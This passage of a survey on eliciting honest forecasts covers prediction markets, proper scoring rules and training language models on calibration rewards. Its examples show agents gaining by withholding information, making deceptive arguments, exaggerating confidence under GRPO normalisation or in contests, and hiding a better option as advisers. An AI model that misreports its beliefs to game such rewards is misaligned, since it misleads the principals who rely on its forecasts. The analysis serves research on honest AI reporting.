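| Llama 3 | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.7% | −0.9% |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The mid-sized Qwen models improved the most, while gpt-oss-120b, one of the larger models, got worse on four of the five tests.

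Gho and colleagues say that trading gives agents an incentive to contribute truthfully, but the experiment doesn't test this. The trader had no money, received no reward and was not trained. Its prompt told it to move the prediction without making anything up, so any honesty could have come from that instruction. The first copy also answered the questions itself instead of predicting a judge's view. The results therefore show that models often improve an answer after reading a criticism. The comparison with the first answer cannot rule out that some of the gain came simply from answering again.

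The trader's goal can conflict with the truth, as in the paper's sample prompt. The question there is whether cleaning dishes with dishwashing liquid is morally wrong, and the first copy has correctly answered 0. The probability can't go any lower, so the trader can move it only by arguing that washing the dishes is immoral. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that the goal could lead to deceptive arguments and that they assumed both copies would act in good faith.

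### Can training make an agent myopic?

A developer can easily write a myopic reward by crediting each trade with only its own profit. It is harder to know whether an agent trained on that reward will ignore the future too.

*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how much it helps later on. The agent gains nothing by learning a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Under this method, Alice's profit on her last turn would not reinforce her silence on the first. But an overseer who judged her first move by its likely effect on total profit would approve of the silence, and training would still teach her to withhold. A developer could make a similar mistake by training on single trades and then keeping whichever version of the model made the most money over a month.

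Myopic rewards may also fail to change what an agent does. In Tran and Yu's trading experiments, rewarding only current profit did not make agents use more of their information, because they were holding back for reasons other than planning. Galanis instructed his agents to ignore later rounds, which made almost no difference to how openly they communicated.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead argues for a system that only predicts. Its safety argument relies on "consequence-invariance", which roughly means that training should not favour a prediction because of the effects it would have. Such a system would have no later trade to protect. However, the argument is theoretical and does not show that developers can give a trained model this property.

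Even a perfectly myopic trader would be indifferent to what it says outside the market, so a principal who wants an honest answer in words still has to reward the answer itself.

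## What does training on a proper score teach a language model to report?

A developer can reward a model's answer directly by asking it for a probability and using a proper score as the reward once the event resolves. In theory, the model then does best by reporting the probability its evidence supports. What it learns also depends on which forecasts it tries during training and how the training algorithm processes their scores.

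### The training loop

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events that had already resolved. One sample question was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The model saw only summaries of articles published before a cutoff date. It worked through each question eight times, ending each attempt with a probability. The training program scored all eight attempts against the outcome and subtracted the average score from each. It then made the attempts that beat the average more probable and the others less probable.

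Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 that the regulator will approve the drug, and the model tries three forecasts. The table shows each forecast's negated Brier score minus the average of the three negated scores.

| Forecast | Drug approved | Drug not approved | Average over many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 |
| 0.7 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 |
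| 0.9 | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 |

If the regulator approves the drug, training reinforces a forecast of 0.9 the most, even though the evidence did not justify it, so a single outcome can push the model the wrong way. But over many questions with similar evidence, the event happens 70% of the time, and only the forecast of 0.7 gains on average.

### Rewarding correct answers is not enough

Developers usually train reasoning models on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this encourages guessing. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right receives 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it admits that it doesn't know. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so the model loses nothing by claiming to be certain.

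Their remedy is to subtract a Brier score for the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*. Its expected reward is

*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09.

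The reward for correctness is still necessary. Under the Brier term alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and earn 0, the highest possible reward, while an honest attempt with a 0.7 chance of success would average −0.21. The combined reward has the same problem if it uses the log score. An answer with an even chance of being right would then average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 earned by a deliberate mistake. Because the log penalty is unbounded, no fixed bonus for correctness prevents this at every probability.

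Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

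| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness seems to have claimed near certainty for almost every answer, since its calibration error on HotpotQA equals the share of answers it got wrong. In a separate experiment with maths problems, adding the Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

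Instructions improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. When the researchers told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

### Five rules with the same best report

Every strictly proper rule makes the same report optimal, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise errors in each part of the probability range. Turtel and colleagues trained one copy of their model on each of five rules. The spherical score divides the probability given to the outcome by √(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²), where *r* is the report. The two beta rules concentrate their penalties on low probabilities for Beta(2,8) and on probabilities around 0.5 for Beta(8,8). The table gives results on 965 new questions.

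| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

All five rules improved the forecasts. The event happened in 28.5% of these questions, so always forecasting 0.285 would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

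Beta(8,8) did the least to improve calibration, probably because it gives so little incentive to report accurately near 0 and 1. Its formula implies that the expected penalty for a small misreport is less than a thousandth as large when the forecaster's belief is 0.1 as when it is 0.5. The rule is strictly proper, but a model trained on a limited number of questions gets almost no signal to distinguish 0.05 from 0.1.

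The closer results could be due to luck, since each rule had only one training run. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall scores changed from seed to seed. The models still differed in the kind of error they made, with the log-trained model's forecasts containing less random variation and the Brier-trained model's containing more information about the outcome. The runs also used different amounts of computing, because the Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one.

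### Missing evidence and misreported evidence

A forecaster can score badly because it had little evidence or because it misreported the evidence it had. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. Its agent, AlphaBet, is the open model GLM-4.5-Air, trained with a Brier reward to search a news archive, read articles and give a probability for each possible outcome.

The information gap is how much worse the agent is expected to score because it failed to find evidence. Under the Brier score, it is the average squared difference between the forecast that the whole archive would support on that date and the forecast that the agent's own articles support. The reporting gap is also an average squared difference, between the forecast those articles support and the one the agent reports. Under this score, the two gaps add up to the agent's expected shortfall from a forecaster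 that has read the whole archive and reports the forecast it supports.

Suppose the agent's articles support a probability of 0.7 for the drug. In half of such cases the full archive would support 0.9, and in the other half 0.5. If the agent reports 0.8, its information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and its reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. The total of 0.05 is also the average of (0.9 − 0.8)² and (0.5 − 0.8)². The agent could remove the 0.01 by reporting 0.7, but it would need better research to remove the 0.04.

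Under a proper score, the report with the highest expected reward is the one the agent's evidence supports. The score doesn't guarantee that the agent will find enough evidence or that training will teach it to give that report. Scoring poorly also doesn't prove that a forecaster is dishonest, since an honest one with little evidence can also score poorly.

Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet on 1,028 Polymarket events and tested it on later ones. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX. These scores use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2. A forecaster that gave every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680, not much worse than the untrained model. On Forecast-Dojo, the trained agent still trailed the crowd's forecasts for the same dates by an average of 0.40 in log score.

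To find the source of the improvement, the researchers saved the articles each version of the model found, then had both versions forecast from each set.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by AlphaBet | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Switching to AlphaBet's articles improved the Brier score by about 0.015, while having AlphaBet make the forecast improved it by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from how the model used its evidence. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also forecast slightly better from AlphaBet's articles, so its searches had become more useful in general.

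AlphaBet forecasts the same event on several dates, and each forecast earns its own score. Unlike Alice in the two-bit market, it can't raise a later score by holding back an early forecast. Training on several dates per event instead of one improved the Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.668 to 0.626. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

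Rewarding each date separately also gives the agent no credit for work that helps only on later dates. Ye and colleagues suggest this is one reason that a version that could carry notes from one date to the next did slightly worse than the version without notes.

### How an optimiser can undo a proper score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, normally adds a step to the loop described above. After subtracting the group's average score, it divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. That standard deviation depends on the outcome, so dividing by it is not a harmless change of scale.

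*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two forecasts in a group, the division preserves only which one scored better. Suppose the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens 70% of the time. The 0.9 forecast wins narrowly 70% of the time and loses heavily the other 30%. The division makes each win and each loss count equally, so training favours 0.9.

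Ye and colleagues derive the effect for large groups. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of *p*, and the group's scores have a standard deviation of *s*₁ if the event happens and *s*₀ if it doesn't. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, training pushes the report towards

(*p*/*s*₁) / [*p*/*s*₁ + (1 − *p*)/*s*₀].

With a belief of 0.7 and spreads of 0.2 and 0.4, the target is 3.5/(3.5 + 0.75), or about 0.82. It stays at 0.7 only if the two spreads are equal.

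The spreads are usually unequal because changing a forecast affects the score more when the less likely outcome occurs. For the forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the drug example, the spread is 0.10 if the regulator approves the drug and 0.23 if not. After the division, the exaggerated forecast of 0.9 receives more reinforcement on average (0.36) than the truthful forecast of 0.7 (0.22).

The distortion also grows as training continues. When the sampled forecasts lie close together around a report *r*, the two spreads are in the ratio (1 − *r*) to *r* under any smooth, strictly proper rule. Putting this ratio into the formula gives

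odds of the target = odds of *p* × odds of *r*,

where the odds of a probability are the probability divided by one minus itself. A model that correctly reports 0.7 has odds of 7/3, so its new target has odds of 49/9, a probability of about 0.84. Once it reports 0.84, its target is 0.93. If the event is more likely than not, the reports drift towards 1, and if it is less likely, they drift towards 0.

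Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this drift in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. In a simulation with 20 types of question whose true probabilities they knew, GRPO with a log-score reward pushed the forecasts to 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values allowed. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell.

| Training method | Simulation: calibration error | Gene experiments: calibration error | Gene experiments: accuracy |
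|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |

The model favoured the outcome that occurred almost equally often under both methods, so a developer who tracked only this accuracy would not have noticed the problem. Two other common training algorithms that don't divide by the spread also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the division can exaggerate a forecast, flatten it or move probability between answers. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, it exaggerated forecasts. Under a Brier reward, the model trained with the division scored 0.763 on Forecast-Dojo and the one trained without it scored 0.673, with no significant difference in how often their top choice was right.

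The remedy is to leave out the division, as Ye and colleagues did for AlphaBet. Turtel and colleagues also left out a common penalty for moving away from the original model, because it rewards staying close to that model even when a change would improve the forecast.

Even a numerical safeguard can make a scoring rule improper. To keep the log score finite, a developer may count any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Ye and colleagues show that a forecaster that believes an outcome has a probability of 0.0005 can then expect a better score by reporting zero.

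### Models trained on trading returns

Several groups have trained language models on market results. In *Alpha-R1* (2025), the reward is a portfolio's return above a benchmark, with a penalty if another model finds the reasoning inconsistent. *FinSMART* (2026) uses a market-based reward to train a model that judges the sentiment of financial text. In *AlphaQuanter*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a stock-trading agent that chooses which tools to consult, then tested its financial performance and had people assess its reasoning. *Design and Empirical Study of a Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Investment System* (2026) describes two more such systems, Trading-R1 and FLAG-Trader.

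There seems to be no published test of whether a model trained on profit states accurate probabilities when asked. The trading models that Tran and Yu trained, for example, replied with an order and a note but no probability. Notes are a poor substitute for a scored forecast because what a model writes may not match what it does. When Tran and Yu prompted untrained models to set prices, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and the open models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated when a rival cut its price.

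The closest evidence may come from a model that Damani and colleagues trained by rewarding correct answers. That reward ignored the model's stated confidence, just as a trading reward ignores any probability a model states alongside its order. After this training, the model's stated confidence did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that two models trained for accuracy on the outcomes of events, with no reward for profit, made money on simulated Polymarket bets. One made $52 on $433 of bets and the other made $54 on $428, returns of about 12% and 13%. The better model's profit came almost entirely from questions that the market priced between 0.4 and 0.6. When the price was close to 0 or 1, its bets against the market did no better than chance.

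### Questions without outcomes and beliefs without reports

A scoring rule needs an outcome to compare with the model's report. Turtel and colleagues dropped questions that they could not resolve unambiguously, and AlphaBet learned only from questions with a fixed list of answers on topics that interest Polymarket's users. A principal may also want to know whether a policy would have worked if the government had adopted it, or why a rival company withdrew a product. Later events may never settle such questions, so a developer has to hope that habits learned on scorable questions carry over to them.

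Damani and colleagues' results suggest that calibration carries over only in part to new kinds of question. Their Brier-trained model had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.21 on other kinds. They also sampled many answers to the same question. Since only one answer can be right, the model's confidence in the different answers should add up to at most 1. On unfamiliar tests the total was often higher, so the model was sometimes highly confident in contradictory answers.

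A proper score depends on the report and the event, not on the model's internal estimate. Suppose a model's internal estimate is 0.9 for a type of event that happens 70% of the time. Training on a proper score will teach it to report 0.7. The principal gets a better forecast, but it no longer matches the model's internal estimate.

The written reasoning does not settle whether the two match. Bereket and Leskovec caution that a model can make calibrated predictions without reasoning carefully about uncertainty. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a coherent explanation may not support the forecast that follows it, and that this mismatch is especially hard to detect before the outcome is known.

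In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA results, one model's stated confidence left out information the model had. They measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The correctness-trained model's stated confidence scored only 50%, while the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers scored 72%. With the Brier term in the reward, stated confidence scored 69%. On maths problems the word probabilities scored only 52%, so a developer could not rely on them as a general check on whether a stated confidence reflects what the model knows.

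## Where do scoring rules fail, and what does profit do better?

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only for a forecaster whose sole aim is to maximize its expected score. Many forecasters care more about winning a prize, avoiding risk or doing less research. Any of these motives can distort a report or leave it uninformed, even when the forecast doesn't affect the event.

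### When only the best score wins

Contest organisers usually give a prize to the contestant with the best score instead of paying all contestants according to their scores. Suppose a forecaster believes a drug has a 0.8 chance of approval and knows that its only rival will report 0.9. If the forecaster reports 0.8, it wins only if the drug is rejected, which it considers 20% likely. If it reports 0.95, it wins if the drug is approved, which it considers 80% likely. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0225. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two beliefs, 0.8 and 0.9, to show why contests encourage overconfidence.

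The most accurate contestant may even have no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, describe an event with a true probability of 0.5 and three forecasters who say 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The forecaster who said 0.9 comes closest if the event happens, and the one who said 0.1 comes closest if it doesn't.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest run by Kaggle, a data-science platform. He said afterwards that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of winning a prize.

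Organisers often hope that asking more questions will solve the problem. A commenter from the forecasting platform Metaculus, discussing *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, thought that more than 20 would probably be enough. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that no number is enough in general. Suppose a contest has 32 events, and one forecaster knows which outcome of each is 90% likely, while its rivals always report 0.5. If it reports 0.9 for the likelier outcomes, it wins as long as more than 70% of them occur. If it reports 0.7, it needs only 60%, so the stronger forecaster gains by moving its reports towards its rivals'. The gain is tiny here, because it would lose less than one such contest in a thousand by reporting honestly. Weak contestants gain by exaggerating instead,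 because this makes their scores more variable and a lucky win more likely. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each might win and neither can predict the other's reports well.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty cannot always be strictly best in a contest without a random element. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results but an infinite number of possible reports, so some false reports must do as well as the true one. Their remedy is a lottery. With *n* contestants and a score of 1 minus the squared error, each contestant wins with probability

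1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).

These probabilities add up to 1, and each contestant's chance rises in proportion to its own proper score. In the drug example, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if it reports 0.8 and 49.4% if it reports 0.95. For a contest on many independent events, the organiser can hold one draw per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most draws.

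The lottery's drawback is how much it depends on luck. If one of 100 contestants forecasts perfectly and the other 99 are always certain and always wrong, the perfect forecaster has only a 2% chance of winning each draw, and each of the others has almost 1%. An organiser may want to be 95% sure of choosing someone whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best. Frongillo and colleagues give formulas that guarantee this with about 1,500 events in an ordinary contest among honest forecasters, but only with about 440,000 in the lottery. They also describe a method that needs far fewer events than the lottery, if the organiser will accept reports that are only close to the contestants' beliefs.

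Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, and think the randomness is an important reason. They propose scoring each contestant against the best combination of the other contestants' forecasts, chosen using the outcomes. If an unlikely event happens, a contestant who said 0.06 might be compared with an estimate of 0.04 instead of 1. This makes a lucky win less likely, but they have not proved that honesty is the best strategy under this scoring.

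### When one report reduces the next payment

Even if nobody is trading, a forecaster that reports more than once may have a reason to withhold information when the principal pays for improvement. Under a market scoring rule, for example, the payment is the new forecast's score minus the score of the latest public forecast. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example of the problem.

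An expert is forecasting a company's earnings. Every signal about the earnings is wrong by the same unknown amount and is equally likely to be too high or too low. One signal does not reveal the earnings, but the average of a high one and a low one does. The expert receives a signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. The company announces its earnings on Wednesday.

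If the expert reveals its signal on Sunday, Monday's signal has a 50% chance of being wrong in the other direction, which would let the public work out the answer. After revealing its signal, the expert can announce the answer first only if the first two signals match and the third differs, which happens 25% of the time. If the expert says nothing on Sunday, it will know three signals by Tuesday while the public knows one. There is a 75% chance that the three signals are not all the same, which would let the expert announce the exact answer first. The expert should therefore stay silent on Sunday under the log score or any other score that rewards an exact answer highly enough.

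If the expert reports on both days, its total pay is

(score of Sunday's report − score of the opening forecast) + (score of Tuesday's report − score of Monday's public forecast).

A candid report on Sunday improves Monday's public forecast, which increases the last deduction. If the principal pays each report's score separately and subtracts nothing, neither report affects the payment for the other, and the expert does best to state its belief on both days. The principal can still subtract a benchmark that the expert cannot influence, such as the opening forecast. It must also score both dates whether or not the expert reports, for example by treating silence as a repeat of the opening forecast. The disadvantage is that on Tuesday the principal pays the expert for what the public already learned on Monday.

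The problem extends beyond this unusual example. Ban proves that when signals are normally distributed and the principal pays for improvement in the Brier score, an expert who expects others to be honest never does best by being honest immediately. He recommends multiplying each forecast's score by a factor that falls over time before subtracting one score from the other. Chen and colleagues discount the whole difference instead, which leaves some reason to bluff, but Ban's method can remove that reason. His method fails when the outcome and one signal together determine the other signal, as in his own Sunday example, though separate scores still work in that case.

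### Caution, impatience and outside stakes

Proper scoring rules also assume that the forecaster cares only about average pay. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) considers an analyst who earns 100 minus 100 times the squared error and believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer it.

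Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that risk-averse forecasters of yes/no events shade their reports towards 0.5 under all the usual proper scores. Suppose the principal pays *b* times the log score, and the forecaster's aversion to risk is a constant α that doesn't depend on its wealth. Then

odds of the report = (odds of the belief)^(1/(1 + α*b*)).

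If α*b* is 1, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) reports 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). Halving the payments would raise the report to 0.81, but would also halve the reward for being informed.

A better remedy is to pay the forecaster with chances of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster then either wins the prize or doesn't, so whatever their attitude to risk, they want the highest chance of winning. The contest lottery has the same advantage. Without a lottery, a principal who doesn't know the forecaster's attitude to risk can learn little. Liu and Saona show that for a standard family of risk preferences, a rule that is proper at every degree of risk aversion can reveal at most which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely.

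The lottery does not solve the problem of outside stakes. Suppose that in the log-score example α is 0.01 and *b* is 100, and the forecaster also owns an asset worth 100 if the regulator approves the drug and nothing otherwise. It will report about 0.65 instead of 0.75, because a low report insures it against rejection. If it were paid in lottery tickets, it would still have some reason to understate, since the prize is worth more to it when the asset pays nothing. A risk-neutral owner of the same asset would report honestly, as long as nobody trades on the report.

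*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a strictly proper score also becomes improper if the forecaster discounts later pay. Suppose the principal pays 1 minus the squared error, immediately if the event happens but a year later if it does not. A forecaster who believes the event has probability 0.7, and who values money in a year at 90% of its present value, will report 0.72. The principal can avoid this by paying on the same date in either case.

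### When research costs more than it earns

Even without these motives, a proper score may pay a forecaster too little to justify doing any research. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the value of new information to a scored expert is the Bregman divergence between the expert's new and old beliefs. For the Brier score, this is the square of the change in belief, so information that changes the belief only slightly earns very little.

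Suppose research will move a forecaster's belief from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability, and the principal can pay between 0 and 1,000. If the principal pays 1,000 × (1 − squared error), the forecaster expects to receive 750 without research and 760 with it, so the forecaster won't do research that costs 50.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the bounded proper score that makes research most worthwhile. The best score has a V-shaped convex curve *G* with its point at the opening probability. In the example, it pays 1,000 if the forecaster reports a probability above 0.5 and the event happens, or below 0.5 and it does not, and otherwise pays nothing. The forecaster expects 500 without research and 600 with it, so it will do research costing up to 100, ten times the limit under the Brier score. In general, if research raises the expected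 payment by a fraction *c* of the maximum under the best score, it may raise it by as little as *c*² under the Brier score.

This score pays the forecaster exactly what a fee of 500 and a trade of 1,000 contracts at 0.50 would. It also has the weakness of a fixed-size trade, because it rewards a report of 0.51 as much as one of 0.99. The principal can fix this by mixing in a strictly proper score. If the Brier score makes up a tenth of the payment, the gain from research is still 91, and the forecaster does best only by reporting their exact belief.

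Risk aversion affects effort less predictably than it affects honesty. Liu and Saona calculate how much a forecaster would spend, under the same kind of rule, on research that moves their belief from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. A risk-neutral forecaster would spend up to 25% of the maximum payment, a moderately risk-averse one up to 26.3%, and an extremely risk-averse one almost nothing.

The principal has to know the forecaster's opening probability to use a V-shaped score. Familiar scores are safer when the principal knows less. Chen and Yu study forecasters who can keep refining their forecasts, and judge each score by its worst case (*Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, 2021). The quadratic score, equivalent to Brier's, is best when the remaining refinements are small, and the log score is best when the forecaster is learning a coin's bias from repeated tosses. Chen and Yu limit the average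 payment, which allows the log score's unlimited penalties, whereas Li and colleagues limit every payment.

### What profit adds

Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 paper also describes how a market limits the amount of research. As more traders pay for information, everybody else can learn more from the price and each informed trader earns less, until the gain just covers the cost. In Kyle's single-round example, a lone informed trader earns 5,000 on average, and *M* equally informed traders earn 10,000/((*M* + 1)√*M*) each, which is 1,000 for four and 745 for five. If the research costs 900, only four traders will do it. A principal who scores forecasters separately must decide how many to hire, and pays the fifth as much as the first for the same discovery.

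A scoring rule can also reward only new information, by subtracting the public forecast's score from the forecaster's. But a forecaster that reports repeatedly then has the same reason to hold back as Ban's expert, because its reward depends on others not yet having the information. The principal can remove that reason by keeping all reports sealed and comparing each forecaster with the others' combined forecast, but the public then has to wait for the information.

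Trading also discourages people who know nothing from taking part. In the research example, an ignorant forecaster collects 750 under the Brier payment, while an ignorant trader can expect at best to break even. The principal can make a scoring rule discourage them too by subtracting the opening forecast's score from each payment, so that repeating that forecast earns nothing and a worse one loses money. Forecasters must then be willing and able to pay their losses.

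Traders can also bet more when they are more confident. A Brier score measured against the public forecast partly does this automatically, since a forecaster who disagrees by 0.2 expects four times the reward of one who disagrees by 0.1. But it does not let a forecaster who has spent a year on one question give that question more weight. If the principal let forecasters multiply their scores, any risk-neutral forecaster who expected to beat the public forecast would choose the largest multiplier. The choice of multiplier reveals confidence only if a loss would hurt the forecaster, so this advantage of trading depends on having money at risk, but not on being able to trade again later.

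It is harder to score forecasters well when they choose their own questions. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* notes that forecasters can improve their average Brier score by picking easy questions. A forecaster averaging 0.16 should avoid any event with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, even if it knows that probability exactly. Organisers can require an answer to every question or score a missing answer as if it were the public forecast. Traders, by contrast, look for wrong prices, where a better forecast adds most. But profit also draws them to popular subjects, such as sport on Kalshi.

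Hanson's point on Overcoming Bias that forecasters can choose a flattering score has some force. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters say 0.9 and 0.51. The forecast of 0.51 has the better expected Brier score and the forecast of 0.9 has the better expected spherical score, so each forecaster can claim to be more accurate under a proper rule. But traders can be selective too, by opening several accounts and showing only the best, or by choosing the dates. The early version of Grok 4.20 in Prediction Arena, for example, would have looked skilled if its record had stopped in early February. A principal can prevent this kind of selection without a market by fixing the score, the questions and the dates in advance.

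A market can pay strangers for their evidence, which a scoring rule cannot easily do. The principal doesn't have to know who might have evidence or what it would cost them to get it, and other traders' losses can cover much of the reward. But the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1971 that the private gain from knowing something early can exceed its value to society. Suppose the regulator has already made its decision on the drug and will announce it tomorrow. A trader who spends 20 to find out today might make 34 from people who don't know. If nobody treats a patient or plans a factory differently in the meantime, the 34 only changes hands and the 20 is wasted. Several traders may each spend that much trying to be first.

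Early knowledge is valuable to society if it improves a decision, but trading profit does not measure that value. In Kyle's model, the insider's profit doubles when noise trading doubles, although the information is no more useful. With a scoring rule, the reward can be based on what the answer is worth to the principal, but the principal must find and pay the forecasters itself.

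## What changes when the forecast is advice that someone acts on?

Unlike a weather forecast, which does not change the weather, an adviser's report can change what the principal does. The principal then sees only the result of the action it chose.

Suppose a company can launch a product through campaign A or campaign B. Its adviser believes that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. The adviser reports a probability of success for each, and the company runs the campaign with the higher reported probability. The company pays the adviser according to the Brier score of the forecast for that campaign.

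If the adviser is honest, the company runs A, and the adviser's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser instead reports A as 0.05 and B as 0.1, the company runs B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The adviser therefore lowers its expected loss by hiding the better option. The false figure for A adds nothing to that loss, because the company never runs A and so never scores that forecast.

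The adviser prefers B because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. If A had a 0.95 chance of success, the adviser would expect a loss of about 0.05 on it and would recommend it honestly. The log score has the same fault. An adviser rewarded under either score may give good advice for years and start to mislead only when the best option is also the most uncertain.

### Paying for success as well as accuracy

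In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the company applies a fixed rule to the adviser's report to make its choice, no score can make the adviser strictly prefer honesty about every option. The adviser can always change its figure for some rejected option without affecting the choice or its own pay.

The company can still get the best recommendation and an honest forecast for it. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a rule, proposed by Othman and Sandholm, that pays 2*r* − *r*² if the chosen action succeeds and −*r*² if it fails, where *r* is the reported probability of success. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus a bonus of 1 for success. Damani and colleagues rewarded language models for their answers in the same way. An honest adviser who believes the action will succeed with probability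 *p* expects to receive *p*², which is 0.36 if the company runs A and 0.01 if it runs B, so the adviser has no reason to hide A.

The rule works because an honest adviser's expected reward, given by the convex curve *G*, rises as the probability of success goes from 0 to 1. For the ordinary Brier score, the curve falls until 0.5 and then rises, so a likely failure can be worth more to the adviser than a moderately likely success.

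The problem returns when several advisers trade in a market scoring rule that uses this score, because traders are paid only for improving the forecast for the chosen action. In an example that Chen and Kash take from Othman and Sandholm, the market's forecasts are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, but a trader knows that B's true chance is 0.75. Correcting B to 0.75 earns nothing, because the company still chooses A. If the trader reports 0.81, the company chooses B, and the trader expects to earn 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20, for bringing B's forecast closer to the truth. A later trader with the same knowledge gains nothing by correcting B to 0.75, so the forecast can stay wrong.

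### Trying the worse option sometimes

Another remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen, so that any forecast might be tested. Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper score exists whenever this condition holds. The principal can score the forecast for the action it takes and divide that score by the probability it had assigned to choosing that action.

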